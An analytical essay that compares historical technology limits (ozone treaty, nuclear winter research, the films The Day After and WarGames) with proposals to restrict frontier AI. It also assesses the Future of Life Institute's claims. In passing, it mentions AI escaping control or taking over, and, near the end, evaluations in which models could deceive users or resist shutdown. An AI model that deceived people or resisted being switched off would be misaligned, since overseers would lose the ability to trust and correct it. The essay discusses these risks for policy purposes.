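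The parties have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances covered by the treaty. In 2022 the science panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. The treaty also slowed global warming, because CFCs are greenhouse gases. A team that included Andersen estimated in 2007 that the treaty had delayed climate change by seven to twelve years. FLI tells this history more accurately than Arkhipov's, partly because Andersen shares the credit with 200 or 300 other people.

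### Solomon's test and how AI differs

Solomon thinks people solve environmental problems when the threat is personal, perceptible and practical to fix. In *Interview with Susan Solomon* (Drollette, 2023), she applies this to smog, leaded gasoline and herbicides as well as ozone. Skin cancer made the ozone problem personal, satellite images made it perceptible, and substitutes made it practical to fix.

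In 2025 the hosts of the Center for Humane Technology podcast asked her to extend the lesson to AI. She stressed that she was no expert and said AI might be very different. Chemical companies had no great reason to hold on to CFCs, she said, since they could sell something else, but AI companies were thinking about enormous profits. In her view the public would have to demand change, and most people did not understand what AI was. She also doubted that society shared the hosts' fears.

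One host suggested that AI companions could make the threat feel personal because they affect people's friends and families. They could, but a public angry about companions will probably demand rules on companions, not a limit on superintelligence. *From Ozone to AI*, the Center for Humane Technology's newsletter about the interview, turns the three conditions into a general rule that when people feel them, "people move—and institutions follow". But Solomon told the podcast that there was hardly any public demand for the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added a group of greenhouse gases to the Montreal Protocol. The US Senate ratified it in 2022 because both industry and environmental groups wanted it. Once a treaty exists, support from industry may be enough to extend it.

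Her remark that people should always ask how hard a mistake would be to undo is more useful for AI. CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, so waiting for complete proof was dangerous. Losing control of a superintelligent system might be impossible to reverse, which is a good reason to act before the harm becomes perceptible, though it does not make a treaty easier to negotiate.

Verification would also be harder. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air wherever factories release them. In 2018 they noticed that the level of one CFC was falling too slowly, and others later traced much of the excess to eastern China. No similar measurement can reveal a secret AI project. Scher's proposed treaty would ban the largest training runs and put AI chips in sites that inspectors could monitor. He thinks big data centers would be easy to find, because a single high-end chip uses about as much power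 as a home. Small ones would be harder to find. He also estimates that about three factories make the essential component of all high-end AI chips. The treaty would ban some AI research too, and he admits that verifying this is a weak point.

| | BWC | Montreal Protocol | Limit on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of harm | Disease was familiar, but weapons programs were easy to hide | High after 1985 | Some harms are visible; loss of control is still a prediction |
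| Substitutes | Nuclear deterrence, for the superpowers | Available for nearly every use | Narrower AI tools, for some uses |
| Number of producers | Few military programs, but many capable laboratories | About a dozen companies at first | A few leading developers and about three key chip factories |
| Ease of verification | Very low; no inspectors | High; few factories, and measurable emissions | Moderate for large data centers, low for research |
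| Military or commercial value | Doubtful military value, almost no commercial value | Widely useful, but replaceable | Very high in both respects |

AI looks most like CFCs in the number of producers and least like them in value. Scher contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Comparing a market with a company's value exaggerates the gap, but Nvidia's sales alone were still about $130 billion in its 2025 financial year. Scher is rightly cautious about precedents, also noting that governments own nuclear weapons whereas private companies develop most AI, and that people do not yet agree that AI is dangerous.

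### FLI's campaign and the case against a ban

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now uses treaty history directly in the film "Can Diplomats Save The World Again?", which it announced in a newsletter along with the AI Treaty Builder. FLI did not name the film's historical cases in the newsletter, but it did report that companies were becoming more open to limits. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the option to slow or pause frontier development, and OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body with the authority to slow it. American CFC makers, who were losing ground to European rivals, had similar reasons to prefer rules that bound everyone. Unlike the CFC makers, AI companies have no equally profitable substitute to sell.

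FLI's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence goes further than slowing down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further still. It proposes a treaty and argues that a halt is the only acceptable way to deal with the risk of AI taking over.

In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira hosted a debate on FLI's call for a ban. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued that any legal definition of superintelligence would include systems people want. He expected that by about 2030 AI would have largely solved mathematics and would surpass everyone at coding and legal reasoning, without being especially dangerous. He also argued that a ban would hinder safety research, because researchers have to build at least large parts of a system to learn whether it is safe. Allowing only one approved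 group to do this, he said, would give it a dangerous monopoly.

Tegmark replied that the law does not need to define superintelligence. It could require companies to show independent experts that their systems would not, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government, much as drug companies must prove that medicines are safe. He cited thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that he said had left more than 100,000 American babies without arms or legs. It harmed at least 10,000 children worldwide. Very few were American because an official at the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the drug, which supports his case for requiring proof of safety better than his own version does.

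His answer deals with the definition but not with Ball's other worries. A regulator with power over such a general technology might use that power to protect existing businesses, for instance by rejecting systems that threatened jobs. Ball would rather rely mostly on liability and on controls at physical bottlenecks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures could hinder terrorists but would do little about a system that escaped its developers' control, and Ball concedes that nobody could sue after human extinction. The two disagree mainly about how likely extinction is.

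Ball also doubted that governments would cooperate on a ban, and recent diplomacy gives his view some support. At a forum that FLI cosponsored in September 2026, ministers and UN officials called on countries to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at a UN conference that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The November talks frustrated FLI, which wrote in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "we must take the issue elsewhere".

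## Nuclear winter, The Day After and the power of warnings

Governments seldom agree to limit a technology until something frightens them. FLI gave its 2022 award to scientists who warned that smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet, and its 2023 award to the makers of two films about nuclear war, *The Day After* and *WarGames*. It credits both groups with changing policy at the highest level. That claim holds up well for *WarGames*, fairly well for the effect of nuclear winter on Mikhail Gorbachev, and poorly for *The Day After*.

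### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat from a nuclear explosion over a city can ignite material kilometers away, and the blast wrecks buildings and starts more fires in the rubble. If enough fuel is burning close together, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upward.

The effects depend mostly on how high the soot rises. Soot in the lower atmosphere comes down within days or weeks, much of it in rain. The stratosphere has no rain, so soot can stay there for years. The soot also absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which lifts the soot higher. As winds spread it around the world, less sunlight reaches the ground, the land cools, rainfall drops, and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war. A committee of scientists set out this chain of causes in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear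 War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered.

For decades, people who studied nuclear war had looked at blast, radiation and damage to the ozone layer but paid little attention to smoke. In 1982 Jeannie Peterson, an editor at the Swedish journal *Ambio*, commissioned articles on how a nuclear war would affect the environment. In one, the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks argued that smoke from burning forests, cities and oil would cause "twilight at noon".

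Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues then calculated in a 1983 paper in *Science* that a war of several thousand megatons could reduce sunlight to a few percent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without oceans to keep the land warmer. Soviet researchers, including Georgiy Stenchikov, also found severe cooling using a three-dimensional model. The Future of Life Institute says in *Future Of Life Award 2022* (2022) that the Soviet work confirmed the American predictions. That is a little generous, because the two teams made similar assumptions about the amount of smoke.

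Sagan announced the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, almost two months before *Science* published them. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Powell accuses Sagan's team of putting publicity ahead of scientific review. The charge is only partly fair, since about a hundred scientists had examined a draft at a closed meeting that spring.

### The dispute over soot

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), a history of the debate, reports that larger studies later in the 1980s moderated the most extreme temperature estimates but still predicted a catastrophe. Sagan concluded that striking first made no sense, because even a country that destroyed its enemy's weapons in a surprise attack would ruin its own harvests. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". He didn't deny that smoke might cool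 the climate, but said there were too many uncertainties to know.

Scientists at universities and civilian agencies still mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that little of the soot would get high enough to matter. Toon and Alan Robock, both FLI winners, objected that the team had assumed too little fuel in the burning area. Ross attributes much of the laboratories' skepticism to their interest in building weapons. The laboratories do have that interest, but many of their opponents want disarmament, and neither motive is evidence of who is right about the soot.

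In 2025 the National Academies committee, which ran no models of its own, found broad agreement that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the world substantially. The studies conflict over how much soot would get there. Modern cities may burn differently from those of the 1940s, nobody understands well how rubble burns, and rain might remove much of the soot on its way up. Many older studies also assumed that tens of thousands of large warheads would explode, more than today's arsenals could supply. The committee suggested that researchers study wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single explosion, and compare the results from different models. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

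FLI was therefore too confident when it wrote in 2022 that scientists predict nuclear winter would kill most people on Earth, because only some do. That August, a team including Robock and Toon estimated that more than five billion people could die of hunger after a war between the United States and Russia. But their estimate depends on a very large amount of soot reaching the stratosphere, which other scientists dispute.

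In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could rise high enough to damage harvests in Asia, but it stayed low and its effects were regional. His mistake doesn't refute nuclear winter, because a burning city could produce a much stronger updraft. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 did reach the stratosphere, and sunlight lifted it further, as the theory predicts.

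### How viewers reacted to The Day After

Brandon Stoddard, who ran ABC's film division, got the idea for *The Day After* when he saw *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. He wanted to show what nuclear war would mean for ordinary Americans. The film follows people in and around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, as a crisis in Germany turns into nuclear war. One family is preparing for a daughter's wedding when the missiles launch. Her fiancé dies in a fireball, squatters kill her father, and she dies of radiation sickness.

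The filmmakers called *The Day After* apolitical. They dropped a reference to American missiles in Europe and refused the Pentagon's demand that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war. But the director, Nicholas Meyer, later admitted in the Los Angeles Times' *The three filmmakers who saved the world* (2023) that he had hoped to stop Ronald Reagan from winning a second term.

About 100 million people watched the broadcast of *The Day After* on November 20, 1983. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organized viewing parties, and conservatives warned of hysteria. Overpeck (2012) reports in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* that neither side got the reaction it expected. Hotlines for distressed viewers were mostly quiet. A television news program followed two families who disagreed about disarmament, and neither changed its views.

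Two groups of researchers surveyed people before and after the film. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) describe random national telephone polls on the evening of the broadcast. They found no shift in opinion on weapons or nuclear war, though a patriotic reaction that helped Reagan was a small surprise. They also checked how many people contacted the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and saw no sign of a new movement.

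Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. They asked about feelings and intentions as well as policy, and found larger changes. After the film, people thought about nuclear war more. They considered themselves less likely to survive a nuclear war, were less eager to survive one, and had less faith that they could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

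These results are compatible, because people can become more worried without changing their view of what the government should do, and can intend to act but not do so. Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film, which suggests that the publicity mattered as much as the film. Other news may have contributed too, since American missiles were arriving in West Germany that week.

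The film had few people left to convert. By 1982, polls showed that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, but about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honor one. A film about the horror of war couldn't resolve that doubt. It did recruit some committed activists, an effect that an opinion poll would not pick up. Kimball (2023), in *40 Years After 'The Day After'*, recalls that it inspired him to help start an antinuclear group at his university, and he went on to lead the Arms Control Association.

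### WarGames and the computer security directive

In *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager looking for new computer games breaks into the system that controls American nuclear weapons. He starts a simulated war that the military mistakes for a real attack. The machine keeps trying to win the game until it learns, by playing tic-tac-toe against itself, that some games have no winner.

Reagan knew the family of Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, and watched it at Camp David on its opening weekend. Days later he asked his generals whether such a break-in could happen. According to Common Dreams' *Picturing Armageddon*, the reply after a review was "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months later Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on protecting government computers. FLI says 18 months, but it is right that the film and the directive are connected.

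Experts had known about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had been warning about it since 1967, and he advised the film's writers. The film prompted a president to ask the question. The response was imperfect, because the directive gave the National Security Agency such a large role in civilian computing that Congress passed a law in 1987 to limit that role.

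Governments have more often resisted films about nuclear war. In 1959 the United States Information Agency called *On the Beach*, in which fallout kills everyone on Earth, inaccurate, and its criticism of the fallout had some merit. In 1965 the BBC withheld *The War Game*, which it had commissioned, as too horrifying to broadcast. In 2025 the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency objected to *A House of Dynamite*, in which American interceptors miss an incoming missile. The agency said the interceptors had a 100% success rate, but the Center for Arms Control puts it at 55% in controlled tests. An award for *WarGames* alone would give a misleading picture of how officials respond to such films.

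*WarGames* succeeded partly because Reagan could turn it into a question that specialists could answer. Fixing the problem also didn't require the Soviet Union's consent or giving up any weapons. In StarTalk's *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War*, Lasker says the film also led Reagan to try to reduce the threat of nuclear war, but there is much less evidence for that.

### Reagan, Gorbachev and the INF Treaty

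The Future of Life Institute makes a similar claim for *The Day After*. According to its *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023), Reagan's memoir reveals that the film changed his mind about nuclear policy, "leading him to sign" the INF Treaty of 1987. The treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

Reagan watched the film on October 10, 1983, and wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". But he concluded, in the diary and again in the memoir, that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Deterrence was already his policy, and on November 18, before the broadcast, he wrote that the film showed why his administration must keep doing what it was doing. Gizmodo infers from these entries that he thought the film vindicated him.

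Meyer remains confident that the film persuaded Reagan. He told the Los Angeles Times that Edmund Morris, Reagan's official biographer, had only seen the president "flip out" after Reagan watched the film. Morris did not take on that role until 1985, so he probably learned of the reaction from Reagan's diary.

The dates are also a problem for FLI. Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles in November 1981, almost two years before he saw the film. He had also said in a radio address in April 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war, a belief that Overpeck suggests he took from the film. The Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* traces his hatred of nuclear weapons to 1945, when his film studio stopped him from reading an antinuclear poem at a rally.

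Reagan also did not change course on missiles after the broadcast. He went ahead with deploying them in Europe, and the Soviet negotiators walked out three days after the film aired. Talks resumed in 1985, the year Gorbachev came to power. The treaty became possible in February 1987, more than three years after the film, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also limit Reagan's planned missile defenses.

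Some scholars give the film more credit. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argued that Reagan turned toward conciliation by January 1984, before Gorbachev could have been the reason. She pointed to the film, a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war plans, and the scare over the Able Archer exercise. The timing fits her argument, and Reagan's diary entry for November 18 also records the briefing and his view that Soviet leaders were so afraid of attack that somebody ought to reassure them. But Reagan had met the Soviet ambassador in February 1983 to explore better relations, so the change had begun before the film.

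David Craig, a television producer and professor, makes a broader case in his book *Apocalypse Television*. In *The Power of Movies, Then and Now*, a favorable review, Intondi (2024) argues that the film, the freeze movement and the huge New York protest of 1982 together helped lead Reagan to sign. In *The Good Guys Win*, a dissertation on Reagan's use of fiction, Griffin (2018) argues that stories were essential to how Reagan understood the world. That makes it more plausible that the film affected him, but it doesn't show that it changed what he did.

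Historians also disagree about the main cause of the treaty. Some credit the American military buildup. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, credits the antinuclear movement and notes that Gorbachev and his advisers denied that the buildup was responsible. Melvyn Leffler, in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), emphasizes Reagan's desire to negotiate, which reassured Gorbachev. The film could have helped by strengthening the movement or by adding to Reagan's fear of war, but neither possibility shows that it led him to sign.

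FLI's more careful 2022 claim is that the acceptance of nuclear winter by scientists on both sides "helped persuade" Reagan and Gorbachev to cut their arsenals. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to act, and Ross thinks he took nuclear winter far more seriously than Reagan's administration did. Gorbachev's recollection came long afterwards, and he also had an ailing economy to think about, but it is direct testimony.

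The evidence for Reagan is thinner. In a 1985 interview he cited nuclear winter as a reason nobody could win a nuclear war, comparing it to a volcanic eruption in the 1800s that had brought snow in July. That year his Pentagon told Congress that the theory strengthened the case for missile defense. According to Overpeck, he had reacted similarly to *The Day After*, ordering faster work on missile defense. Leaders can find a warning convincing and still treat it as a reason to do what they already wanted.

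### Using films and forecasts to warn about AI

Javorsky repeated FLI's account of Reagan in a November 2023 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, "Hollywood, nuclear war, and the art of saving the world". The Bulletin's summary, which Salisbury CND (2023) reposted, gives the treaty as one of many examples of how art can change policy, though *WarGames* would have been a better one. FLI drew a lesson for AI in its annual report for 2023, but there is none in its announcement of the award or in the Bulletin's summary.

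FLI had already made a warning film, "Artificial Escalation", about AI in nuclear command systems. In the film, set in 2032, the United States and China have both adopted the technology to give commanders better information and more time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' accompanying essay, *'Artificial Escalation'*, explains why such systems could instead make a crisis harder to control. Nobody has data from a real nuclear war to train them on. Two rival systems could also push each other to extremes, as trading algorithms did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and missiles launched as a result could not be recalled, whereas share prices mostly recovered the same day.

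The sponsors of the bill against autonomous nuclear launches joined FLI's screening at the US Capitol. They had introduced the bill in April 2023, before the film came out, so the film can't have given them the idea. FLI was using the film to support an existing campaign, much as the freeze movement had used *The Day After*. FLI paired the film with a discussion of the bill, which gave the audience something specific to support. This may help to avoid the helplessness that Schofield and Pavelchak found.

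An earlier FLI film, "Slaughterbots" (2017), shows the risk that vivid fiction will make an uncertain forecast look like an established fact. It depicted swarms of tiny drones that recognize people's faces and kill them. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, called the film sensationalist. He doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, and he thought defenses would be available. Tegmark, Aguirre and two colleagues replied that the technology was close and the defenses inadequate. Viewers could not have judged from the film who was right.

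Fiction can still explain a danger better than a technical paper. *Introduction* (Drollette, 2026), which opens a Bulletin issue on doomsday films, cites David Kirby, a former geneticist who thinks films sometimes do more than academic work to bring concerns about new technology alive. His example is *Gattaca*, a 1997 film about a society that treats genes as destiny. Walter Parkes, who co-wrote *WarGames*, made a similar point about AI on StarTalk, saying films can help people deal with its opportunities while staying aware of its dangers.

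Nuclear winter is a weaker precedent for AI safety than it looks. It might seem the closer one because in both cases researchers have warned of a catastrophe that nobody has seen. FLI doesn't seem to have made this comparison, and its page on the 2022 award doesn't mention AI. The nuclear winter scientists were studying a weapon that existed, and they could draw on the physics of smoke and sunlight and on records of burned cities and volcanic eruptions. Even with the physics, scientists have argued about soot for more than forty years. People who predict that a superintelligent system would escape control are describing a machine nobody has built, and they have no comparable theory of how it would behave.

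Advocates of limits on AI can reply that governments didn't need to settle the argument about soot before cutting their arsenals, because even a modest chance of global famine was reason enough. They can also point out that nuclear winter scientists could not burn a city to test their models, but AI developers can give an existing system a chance to deceive its users or resist being switched off, and see what it does. Such tests can't show what a superintelligent system would do, but they give officials something to check, as *WarGames* did for Reagan's generals.
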